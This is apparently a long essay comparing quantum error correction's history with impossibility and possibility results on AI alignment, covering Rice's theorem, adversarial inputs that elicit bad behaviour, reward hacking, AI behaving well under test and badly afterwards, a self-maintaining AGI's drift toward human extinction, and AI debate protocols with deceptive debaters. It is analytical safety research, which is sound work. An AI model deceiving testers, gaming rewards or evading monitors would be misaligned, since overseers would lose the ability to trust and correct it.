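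The National Security Agency and the Defense Department also helped fund the NIST ion group's work early on, Christopher Monroe recalled in *Interview of Christopher Monroe* (Zierler, 2021). They attached few conditions and expected only a short yearly email in return. An agency that makes and breaks codes has reason to give a small grant even if there is only a slight chance that someone could build a codebreaking machine, so the funding shows that the agencies took the threat seriously, but not that they expected the machine to work. A retrospective from Los Alamos National Laboratory likewise says that Shor's paper turned quantum computing from a thought experiment into a "strategic priority".

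### Gates from a clock laboratory

Artur Ekert, a physicist at Oxford, explained Shor's algorithm at an atomic physics conference in Boulder, Colorado, that summer (NIST dates the talk to July, while Shor dates it to August). Cirac told NIST that he and Zoller then became "obsessed with the problem of how to build a quantum computer". Their design held a row of ions in a trap. Lasers set the state of each ion, and the ions' shared rocking motion carried information between them.

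Wineland's group at NIST, also in Boulder, already had most of the equipment. It had been cooling trapped ions almost to rest and looking for ways to entangle them, because entangled ions make better atomic clocks. The group could go back to clocks if quantum computing failed. By Monroe's account to Zierler, it had data from its first gate before the end of 1994. In December Wineland offered Monroe a permanent job building the parts of a quantum computer, five months before Shor submitted his first code.

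The gate appeared in print on 18 December 1995, next to one from Jeff Kimble's group at Caltech that used atoms and photons in a small cavity. Physics Today's *Labs Demonstrate Logic Gates for Quantum Computation* reported both. The following August, Haroche and Raimond called such experiments "the main reason" for quantum computing's sudden popularity. They were experts in the same kind of experiment and had no wish to promote quantum computers, so their testimony carries some weight. But they were explaining a popularity they thought undeserved, and they wrote in the same article that Shor's algorithm had "fueled considerable interest".

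Haroche also gave a reason to doubt that the hardware was the original cause. He told Physics Today in March 1996 that his group had shown one quantum system controlling another in 1994, "at a time when logic gates were not yet fashionable in quantum optics". He considered a large quantum computer impossible, and said that whether to call such experiments first steps towards one was "a matter of taste". Much of the change between 1994 and 1996 was that the algorithm had let physicists imagine a new use for these experiments.

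The gates were far too poor to settle whether a large machine could work. Haroche and Raimond used the ratio R of relaxation time to gate time, which was only about 10 for the NIST gate. By their estimate, factoring a 400-bit number without error correction required an R of 4 × 10¹¹, 40 billion times higher.

### What the proofs changed

The argument for crediting the proofs rests on what people said was possible before and after them. At a conference in Santa Barbara on 17 December 1996, Preskill said that earlier hopes of controlling errors "could have been dismissed as wishful thinking". After the work on fault tolerance, he thought the case against any fundamental obstacle was "considerably stronger". Shor writes that the threshold theorem showed that quantum computers "might be technologically possible" and set off a burst of research into building them.

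The second half of Shor's claim needs qualifying. Cirac and Zoller had published their design, and two laboratories had built gates, before anyone proved a threshold theorem, so the theorem did not start hardware research, though it may have brought many more people into it. The first half is easier to defend, because experimenters began using the threshold in their arguments almost immediately.

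Monroe and Wineland replied to Haroche and Raimond in a letter published in November 1996 as part of Physics Today's *Future of Quantum Computing Proves to Be Debatable*. They admitted that, on results so far, betting against a large quantum computer might be safe. But Shor had told them that error correction might keep a computation of any length stable once R passed a threshold, perhaps between 10⁴ and 10⁸. Their gate would then need to improve by a factor of between a thousand and ten million, instead of 40 billion. They had also put only enough effort into the gate to show the effect, so its R of 10 was weak evidence of what ion traps could do. They called the remaining pitfalls "technical, not fundamental".

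Haroche and Raimond replied that they disagreed on exactly this point. In their view, the probability of decoherence grows exponentially with the size of the system, so known physics would not allow a large enough machine. They admired the codes for what they revealed about decoherence, but wrote that "we do not believe that they could make large-scale quantum computing feasible". They argued that the codes would add detection errors of their own and make experiments that were already very hard much harder.

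Haroche and Raimond's reply did not mention the threshold, although a threshold directly answers the worry about added errors. But Monroe and Wineland had offered them only a private estimate, spanning four orders of magnitude, and no proof. The first papers stating the theorem were only weeks old. The objection about the load on experiments was also sound, since the codes required many more qubits and gates. Haroche and Raimond said that time would settle the question and that this might take a decade.

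### Fourteen objections

At the Santa Barbara conference, where Landauer also spoke, Haroche repeated his argument that ion-trap gates face a built-in limit on accuracy. Preskill accepted that, without heroic efforts, this limit keeps the error rate at or above about 10⁻⁶ per gate, and he proposed that rate as a reasonable target for future hardware. Error correction made Haroche's limit close to an acceptable specification, even though a computation of a billion gates at that rate would suffer about a thousand errors without it.

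The published version of Preskill's remarks includes a table of 14 objections with his responses. It also cites papers from as late as July 1997, so it may describe the dispute some months after the panel. The objections fall into groups according to what could answer them:

| What could answer the objection | Objections in Preskill's table |
|---|---|
| Codes and fault-tolerant methods, in some cases only if the hardware works on many qubits at once | Analogue drift; errors that codes cannot see; fragile entanglement; correction that adds more errors than it removes; slower computation; the need for more qubits; leakage |
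| Better hardware or a better layout | Systematic errors; strongly correlated errors; built-in limits on gate accuracy; inaccurate, slow technology that does not scale |
| A good enough reason to build the machine | Experiments that teach nothing; cost; too few applications |

The seven objections in the top row include the ones that had made quantum computing look impossible in principle. Preskill could answer those with specific results. He mostly answered the hardware objections with expectations, such as that faster gates "can surely be developed". He answered the complaint that quantum computers had few known uses with a call to think of new ones.

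No theorem about noise could give a reason to build a quantum computer. Shor's factoring algorithm gave one, but Preskill was not satisfied with it. He thought the importance of factoring was largely a historical accident. He expected simulating quantum systems to matter more in the long run, a view that some at the conference dismissed as a physicist's bias. He also had hopes for the search algorithm that Lov Grover had published that year, which finds one item among N in about √N steps.

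Landauer accepted the progress on error control but raised other doubts, including whether the technology would be useful if it were absurdly expensive. According to Preskill, Haroche still thought a practical quantum computer would need a revolution in physics. Preskill called both men's scepticism reasonable and said they might yet be right.

Among theorists, the proofs changed what counted as a good objection. Experimenters were divided, and few were enthusiastic. Monroe and Wineland treated the threshold as a target, while Haroche and Raimond, who knew the laboratory problems equally well, doubted that it made any practical difference. Monroe told Zierler that when he left for Michigan, no American university had a group using cold trapped ions for quantum computing. He attributed this to the expense and the prospect of competing with Wineland, not to doubts about the theory.

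### What the paper counts can show

The number of quantum-computing papers rose from 24 in 1994 to 63 in 1995, the largest proportional increase of the decade's second half. Error-correcting codes can't explain much of it, because papers take months to write and publish, and authors must have started many of the 1995 papers before Shor's code was available. Scheidsteger and colleagues attribute the rise to Shor's algorithm, along with advances in quantum cryptography and teleportation.

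Growth slowed to 57% in 1996 and 45% in 1997, then jumped to 78% in 1998. This timing fits the hardware explanation as well as it fits Shor's memory of an outburst after the threshold theorem. NMR computing had arrived in 1996 and 1997, and Preskill pointed out that NMR laboratories had been running simple quantum circuits for years without calling them that. They could join the field without building a new kind of apparatus.

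In 1999 growth fell to 7%, which shows how erratic growth rates are when the counts are this small. The counts also have other defects. Scheidsteger and colleagues included "quantum error correction" among their search phrases, so work on codes raises the total directly, whether or not it persuaded anyone to build hardware. Their search also caught some papers on classical computing with quantum dots, and the database covers computer science conferences poorly. Still, the overall rise is too large for these defects to explain. The number of quantum-computing papers increased almost eighteenfold between 1994 and 2000, while the whole database grew by about a fifth.

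### The argument in 2003

By June 2003 the dispute was even less about noise. *Dreams versus Reality* (Doering, Caves and colleagues, 2003) transcribes a public debate in Santa Fe in which the physicist Daniel Lidar said that Haroche, Raimond, Unruh and Landauer had argued that decoherence would make quantum computing unworkable. He said error-correcting codes and the threshold theorem had disproved "the old skepticism", and the remaining task was to find the best physical system and refine it.

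Howard Brandt was closer to the funders. He worked for the US Army Research Laboratory, which had to judge whether quantum information technology was ready for the Army to use. He agreed with Lidar that the laws of physics did not forbid a large quantum computer. But he spent more of his time on small demonstrations, the size of the worldwide effort and the value of breaking codes, and he said the feasibility of a large machine "remains in question".

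Seven years after the threshold theorems, the opponents mostly argued about usefulness and slow progress. The engineer David Ferry complained that more than twenty years of work had produced only two algorithms. The physicist Julio Gea-Banacloche predicted that people would switch to other encryption before a factoring machine was ready. Only Laszlo Kish returned to the old comparison with analogue computers. The organisers warned that speakers might not believe everything they said, so the debate is better evidence of which arguments seemed worth making than of what anyone believed.

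### What the record cannot separate

The algorithm came before the codes and the theorem, so nobody saw how the proofs would have been received without it. The nearest comparison is the three-qubit code that Peres published in 1985, which Shor found only after writing his own paper. This suggests quantum error correction drew little attention while quantum computers had no known use. The comparison is weak, though, because Peres's code did not correct phase errors.

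The effect of the codes is also hard to separate from that of the threshold theorem, because the two appeared within about eighteen months of each other and participants tend to remember them together. Caves describes error correction as perhaps the most surprising and important finding about quantum mechanics since the 1920s, but he credits the discovery to Shor and Steane and treats the threshold result as part of it. Monroe's interview with Zierler is similarly unclear. He called error correction the most important theoretical advance for his work, but placed its discovery in the late 1990s, although the first codes date from 1995. Some physicists may have changed their minds as soon as they saw that a quantum state could be repaired at all, before anyone had proved that repair works with faulty parts.

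Most of these recollections were given decades later by people who owe their careers to the field. Institutions also tend to emphasize their own contributions. NIST stresses its atomic clocks, while Los Alamos National Laboratory credits its own theorists with the idea of spreading information over entangled qubits and does not mention Shor's or Steane's codes.

Why the funders kept paying is the least certain part. In his 1996 remarks, Preskill acknowledges a grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which probably dates from that year, judging by its number. By then the agency could have been responding to the algorithm, the gates, the codes or all of them. Monroe remembers that the early grants involved little paperwork, but not what the agencies thought their chances were.

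## Impossibility results about AI alignment

The no-cloning theorem did not rule out quantum error correction, because Shor's 1995 code does not copy the state it protects. Some researchers now conclude from impossibility results about AI alignment in computability theory, statistics and complexity theory that nobody can make a highly capable AI system reliably safe. As with the no-cloning theorem, whether that follows depends on whether a useful system has to satisfy the theorems' premises.

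### Programs that no checker can judge

No algorithm can read any AI system's code and always report correctly whether the system will behave acceptably, so alignment cannot be guaranteed this way. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. In the theorem, a program's behaviour is everything it does across all possible inputs. For any set of behaviours P, if some programs have a behaviour in P and others do not, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour is in P.

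The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. For any program M, one can write a new program that runs M and then, if M halts, performs a forbidden action. The new program is safe exactly when M never halts. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short, harmless-looking program that tests the even numbers greater than 2 one by one and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

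For prohibitions like this one, the limit is one-sided, because running a program can confirm that it breaks the rule but can't prove that it never will. Pérez-Acle also shows that any checker that never wrongly approves a program must fail to approve some safe program about as long as the checker. That program searches for evidence that would make the checker approve it, and misbehaves if it finds any. Since the approval would then be wrong, no such evidence can exist, and the program searches forever without misbehaving.

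A time limit makes the problem decidable, because the checker can run each program until time is up. But a checker that is always right can't be much faster than that. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any checker that finishes early enough for the program to do this is wrong about that program.

Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. When Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed none. These rates don't carry over to trained AI systems, which are not random programs. But the experiment shows that a theorem about every program can be true while simple tests work on nearly all of them.

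### Building only what can be checked

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts Rice's theorem but argues that engineers need not start from an arbitrary program. They could begin with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields an infinite collection of systems, all aligned by construction.

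Their systems must also halt, because a system that never halts gives no final output to judge. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always halts, since it takes a fixed number of steps. If the network's input has L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. This is infeasible in practice, because even a 125-character prompt, at eight bits per character, has about 10³⁰¹ possible values.

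Melo and colleagues therefore propose a filter in which a judge function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The whole system then satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the network outputs. However, running the judge takes extra computation every time, and the answer is less useful whenever the default appears.

An AI agent is harder to cover with such a proof because it runs a model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the loop to stop after a set number of steps. Even then, a judge that approves each output separately doesn't guarantee what a long series of approved outputs will do together. Their proof also takes the judge as given, but writing one that captures what people want is a large part of the alignment problem.

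Engineers already use similar ways around Rice's theorem in ordinary software. Pérez-Acle lists several:

| Mechanism | What it does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier in an operating-system kernel | Admits only extension programs that it can prove safe | Some safe programs |
| Gas limit on the Ethereum blockchain | Caps the computation in each transaction | Long computations |
| Runtime monitor | Blocks the forbidden action when a program attempts it | A verdict in advance |
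| Proof-carrying code | Requires every program to arrive with a proof that a machine can check | Safe programs that lack a proof |

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting systems to finite, halting machines does not remove the problem. Checking one fixed finite system is possible in principle, though it sometimes takes an enormous amount of computation. But a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no procedure can certify a safety property across all possible finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita thinks that AGI, a system with broad, open-ended abilities, would need such a universal guarantee because it could rewrite itself into any finite system.

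A second theorem shows that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, this time to the property of staying safe through a change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

That conclusion is too broad, because the theorem assumes that the system's rule for changing itself turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A designer could choose a rule that adopts a new version only if it comes with a proof of safety. This rule never makes a safe program unsafe, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the system can go on changing. The rule would have to reject many safe improvements, though, and for large neural networks the proofs might be too hard to find.

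Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first. A supervisor too simple to represent everything the first system might do would have blind spots, while one general enough to avoid them would need a supervisor of its own. Proof checking partly avoids this regress because a small, fixed program can check the proofs, however capable the system that writes them. Someone still has to state correctly what the proofs should establish.

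### Behaviour that training makes rare

The statistical results concern language models, which assign a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers usually align these models with training that makes unwanted outputs less likely. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if the training makes a behaviour rare but doesn't remove it.

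They describe the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where α is the weight of the bad part before the model receives any input. The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that the bad part goes on behaving badly whatever input it gets, and that the text it produces is measurably different from the text of the good part. Under these conditions, some input exists that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad part alone.

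The proof resembles Bayesian updating. The input is evidence about which part of the mixture should continue the text, so it changes the parts' weights, and enough evidence can outweigh any starting value of α above zero. The theorem guarantees that a certain input length is sufficient, and this length grows only with log(1/α). If training cuts α from one in a thousand to one in a million, the length less than doubles.

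Experiments with a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, followed the predicted pattern. But Wolf and colleagues had no way to extract P₋ from the original model, so they used a separately trained, badly behaved model in its place. This substitution matters because the theorem's most doubtful assumption is that the original model is a mixture containing such a part. Standard language models give every string of text a probability above zero, so in that weak sense no behaviour ever disappears, but this doesn't imply that each unwanted behaviour belongs to a distinct part of the model that stays bad in every context.

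Wolf and colleagues suggest two ways around this result. Developers could limit the length of inputs, since it takes a longer input to make a better-aligned model misbehave. But the formula only gives a length that is enough to do this, and shorter inputs might also succeed. Developers could also control the model while it runs, for example by adjusting its internal activity. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that only the input affects the model after training.

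A filter outside the model can reduce the probability of a particular output to exactly zero, which training alone does not do. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies training that leaves every output possible, combined with filters that have limited computing power. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a related proof by Sarah Ball and colleagues, who construct language models for which no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Like Rice's theorem, this proof shows that bad cases exist. It leaves open whether a developer could avoid them by choosing the model with filtering in mind.

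Quantum error correction also leaves the error rate above zero and still succeeds, because the threshold theorems assume that noise is not directed at the code's weak points. A person trying to make a model misbehave searches for its weak points, and once they find the right input, a failure that would occur once in a trillion random conversations may occur every time. Making failures rarer therefore helps much less against an adversary than against noise.

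### The cost of checking

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that five barriers make it impossible to align highly capable AI through machine learning. One is that a question can have an answer that takes too long to find.

The most precise argument concerns checking whether a system is safe. For any logical formula with true-or-false variables, one can build a system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The system is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true. Checking that is coNP-complete. A single counterexample is enough to refute safety, but no known method can quickly confirm safety for every formula, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

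Yao says that this barrier also applies to systems with a small permitted error rate, such as one in a billion. But the theorem covers only error rates below the smallest nonzero failure rate the system could have. If inputs are m bits long and all equally likely, one bad input gives a failure rate of 2⁻ᵐ. That is above one in a billion only when m is 29 or less, and a computer can check all 540 million 29-bit inputs. For longer inputs, the theorem doesn't cover an error rate of one in a billion, and random testing can show that a system meets it. If three billion random tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

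Random tests, however, are informative only if the system later meets the same kinds of input and behaves the same way. Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI with the wrong goal would look for the exceptions, and might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. This is a serious objection to relying on random tests, but it is an argument about how AI systems might behave, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

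Yao also claims that safe systems form a set of measure zero among all possible settings of a neural network, and that training will therefore almost never find one. In the proof sketch, Yao argues that a small change can always turn a safe network into an unsafe one. This is true at the boundary between safe and unsafe networks, but a network well inside the safe region stays safe after a small enough change. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies met the safety standard. That fraction is small but not zero, and training doesn't choose networks at random.

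A third barrier is that rare disasters are hard to observe. If a disaster occurs once in a million cases, a developer needs about a million independent cases to see one example. This requirement holds when the examples must come from ordinary experience. Developers can also construct or simulate rare situations, but only those they think of.

Großmann collects many more hardness results, including one by Ayushi Agarwal that checking alignment over all inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and undecidable for more general architectures. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results and people may well succeed with restricted systems. But he thinks a general guarantee should cover the worst case, because even a low failure rate leads to failures over many decisions. Yao calculates that a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail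 about every 11.6 days.

### The cost of agreeing

A different kind of limit would remain even with unlimited computing power. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked how long capable AI systems and people would need to coordinate. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, defines alignment as agreement among N agents, some of them human, on M objectives. The agents must come within ε of agreeing on every objective, with probability at least 1 − δ.

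The proof uses communication complexity, which counts the bits that agents must exchange and ignores how much they compute. Each agent starts with information that the others lack, and greater intelligence cannot replace the messages needed to share it. Once M or N is large enough, even perfectly rational agents cannot avoid a substantial overhead.

One way to avoid the bound is to drop the premise that there are many objectives. An AI system that has to match everyone's values on every question falls under the bound, but one that only has to respect a short list of constraints may not. Critics have also pointed out that some bits are much easier to supply than others. The 30 trillion tokens of text used to train a large model contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the model can store, so a lower bound on communication might matter little if ordinary training already supplies most of the information.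 It would still matter if the missing information concerned values that people rarely write down or have not yet settled.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) also shows that some reward hacking is inevitable when there are many possible situations and few samples. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured goal while failing at the intended one. Finite samples miss some rare situations in which reward hacking does serious damage. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on safety-critical situations instead of covering everything evenly, but this helps only if someone can identify the safety-critical situations in advance.

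Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue in *Position* that no method of training from human feedback can closely represent diverse human values, keep computation manageable, and withstand attacks and changing conditions all at once. A designer can still choose which of the three to relax, for example by serving a narrower group of users.

### The claim that error correction cannot help

Some people argue that controlling AGI is impossible in principle. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has collected impossibility results about AI for years, and he calls the limits on checking proofs, software and intelligent agents "unverifiability". In 2021 he wrote that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem was solvable in principle. He thinks researchers should establish that it is solvable before investing in solutions.

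Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that an AGI that maintains itself and makes its own replacement parts would eventually cause human extinction, whatever goals its builders gave it. Some of its components will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help similar components persist, and those will become more common over time. Artificial components need very different conditions from human bodies, so the environment will drift towards conditions in which people cannot live. Landry and Ellen call this substrate-needs convergence, and Landry estimates that it would take less than 500 years.

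An obvious reply is that an aligned AGI would notice the drift and correct it. One critic suggested that it could design a successor with error correction strong enough to keep its values intact almost indefinitely. Ellen answered that this assumes the very ability in dispute, and that the burden of proof lies with those who want to build such machines. He and Landry give four reasons why error correction would fail:

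- Monitoring all the physical effects of one component takes many other components, which have effects of their own.
- Correcting errors in stored bits does not show whether a circuit, or a whole system, is doing the right thing. At higher levels it becomes less clear what counts as an error.
- Detection takes time, and a small effect can spread and grow before anything corrects it.
- Correction removes the harmful variants that it can detect, so those that escape detection become more common.

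The history of quantum computing weakens the first and third reasons. Haroche and Raimond also objected that checks would add errors, but the threshold theorem showed that correction can still work despite them. A quantum code also works without tracking everything that happens to its qubits. Delay is tolerable if errors accumulate slowly enough between rounds. Landry and Ellen do not estimate how fast their errors would accumulate or how fast a system could remove them, so they have not shown that correction must fail.

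The second and fourth reasons are harder to answer from this history. A quantum code defines its valid states before any noise occurs, so "error" has an exact meaning. Digital copying can make accidental changes to an AI's code extremely rare, but a system that keeps learning also changes itself deliberately, and accurate copying preserves the bad changes along with the good. Selection among learning systems might also favour whatever their monitors miss, whereas physical noise doesn't evolve to evade a code's checks. These differences are real, but they don't prove that control is impossible.

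### Where no way out is visible

The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes treating impossibility theorems as design specifications. It cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can satisfy a certain list of reasonable conditions. Economists at first saw only a negative result, but the theorem later helped them decide which condition to relax. According to the thesis, an impossibility result about AI whose only lesson is to avoid the problem entirely would count against this approach.

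Landry and Ellen think safe AGI is impossible in the way that a perpetual motion machine is. The laws of thermodynamics forbid the machine itself, so no design can get around them. The no-cloning theorem forbids only copying, which was one possible means of protecting a quantum state. The alignment results that rule out a checker for every possible program, a match with everyone's values on every question, or a proof that a logical formula is always true look like no-cloning, because an aligned AI system doesn't need any of these.

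The need to recognise harm is much harder to avoid. Melo and colleagues' filter needs a judge, a runtime monitor needs a list of forbidden actions, and a proof of safety needs a definition of safety. The theorems don't show that an adequate definition is impossible, but none of the replies gives one for a system that acts in the open world.

Großmann doubts that a fixed definition exists. People's values conflict and change, and AI systems can change them. He gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless until someone discovers a pathogen that relies on a similar interaction. Any judge that considers consequences would have to know facts that nobody knew at the time. He accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives. He also discusses a proposal to align AI with principles chosen by a fair process rather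 than a single set of values. He thinks this replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process.

Even with a definition, a designer would need to know how much less useful the safe designs are. Knill and Laflamme's condition determines exactly which errors a quantum code can correct. Pérez-Acle proves a similar condition for a gatekeeper that must either admit or reject every program. It can admit every required program and no forbidden one exactly when some set of programs with a reliable membership test includes all the required programs and none of the forbidden ones. Very simple programs of a fixed form meet this condition. Nobody has shown whether the programs people would want from a highly capable AI also meet it.

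## Possibility results about AI alignment: debate, corrigibility and verified safety

Some researchers have tried to prove that alignment is possible, at least under stated conditions. The threshold theorems for quantum computers set a high standard for such proofs. Everyone agreed on the goal, which was for a noisy computer to give the same answers as a perfect one. The theorems related success to a quantity engineers could measure, the physical error rate, and established a critical value for it. They also came with explicit circuits, a limit on the extra qubits and operations needed, and assumptions about noise that experimenters could test. No result about AI alignment has all of these features yet, but work on debate between AI systems, on agents that accept shutdown and on formal proofs of safety has some of them.

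### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Developers train many AI systems on human judgements of their answers, which stops working when the answers are too hard for people to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. The proposal depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

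A small version of one of their examples shows how this could be true. Alice claims that 7 of the numbers from 1 to 16 are prime, when the right answer is 6. The judge can add and has time to test one number, but not all 16. So Alice has to say how many of her 7 primes are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left for the judge to test.

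| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the previous count, then tests 15. Because 15 equals 3 × 5, Bob wins. Alice could not have won by dividing her total differently, because two counts that add up to a wrong total can't both be right. A dispute about the first trillion numbers would take about 40 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

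Irving and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind for an idealised judge, a program H that runs in polynomial time. Working alone, this judge can settle the questions in the complexity class P. If an AI system offers evidence for the judge to check, the judge can settle the questions in NP, such as whether a number has a factor in a given range. In a debate, the answer to a question q is yes if

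there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1,

where Alice chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, and Bob chooses the rest. Every problem in PSPACE has this form. PSPACE contains all the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If the answer is yes, Alice can win whatever Bob says, and if it is no, Bob can win whatever Alice says. With perfect play, the winner therefore reveals the answer.

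The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues called such complexity arguments "analogies only" and treated the central claim as a question for experiments.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Even in the prime-counting example, Bob needs computing power to know which half contains the error. Beth Barnes described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can exploit this, and researchers now call it the obfuscated arguments problem.

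Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that x is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. He would have to factor x to find out which, and RSA relies on that problem being hard. If he guesses, Alice will almost certainly win.

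This also happens in practice. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises earlier work in which debaters on the wrong side built long, complicated arguments that their honest opponents could not concisely rebut.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step of her argument. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can find a wrong step by redoing the work, which takes only about T log T steps of computation for a task of T steps. It can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

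Computer scientists already knew how a weak verifier can check a much more powerful prover, but the main theorems require the task to have an exact mathematical definition. They do not hold in general when the task includes questions that only a person can answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues needed two competing debaters to overcome this limitation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) later presented single-prover protocols for computations that use outside judgement.

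Human judgement also varies between people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an AI system that reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw. For each study, Alice states the probability that a human rater would see such a flaw. If she says 75% and Bob objects, raters examine that study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them see a clear flaw.

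Many small errors in such probabilities could still add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore requires that if every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. The judge then needs a fixed number of human judgements, proportional to K², which can be huge. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem in Lean with different constants, so the 20 million figure depends on how the proof is written and is not a minimum.

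A more basic limit is that a person must be able to check the whole argument, given enough time. A powerful AI system might reach a correct conclusion through reasoning too long for anyone to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this problem open, along with what happens when human judges are consistently wrong about some kinds of question.

### Putting odds on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to short debates but changes Bob's job. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now only states how likely each is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that claim down, and Bob gives new probabilities. Alice scores points in proportion to the error if these imply that his earlier estimate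 was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error falls to about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that she cannot find herself.

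The new rules can also penalise an honest Alice, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every claim. The theorem protects her only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each of its claims is wrong with probability at most ε.

For example, suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. If two of those eight are wrong, the majority disappears. When the two are chosen at random, each of the eight has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, so a 25% error rate is enough to overturn the conclusion every time, and ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 12 steps fails if one step is wrong. When that step is chosen at random, each step has a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 12. With six levels of claims, training needs on the order of ρ⁶ debates before it gives a useful signal, which is about 4,000 for arguments like the drug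 example and 3 million for the mathematical proof.

If an argument is unstable, Bob wins even when Alice is right. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers, but a well-trained Bob still prevents Alice from gaining from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting true answers safer than accepting false ones. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

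The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and became co-authors. The current version dates from July 2026, so other theorists have had little time to examine it.

### What debate experiments have found

In a small experiment in the 2018 paper, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two debating programs chose the pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

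Later experiments used questions about stories that the judge could not read. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate similar questions. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 60% without it, while weaker language models acting as judges reached 76% with debate and 48% without it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that judges are more accurate when the debaters have been trained to win.

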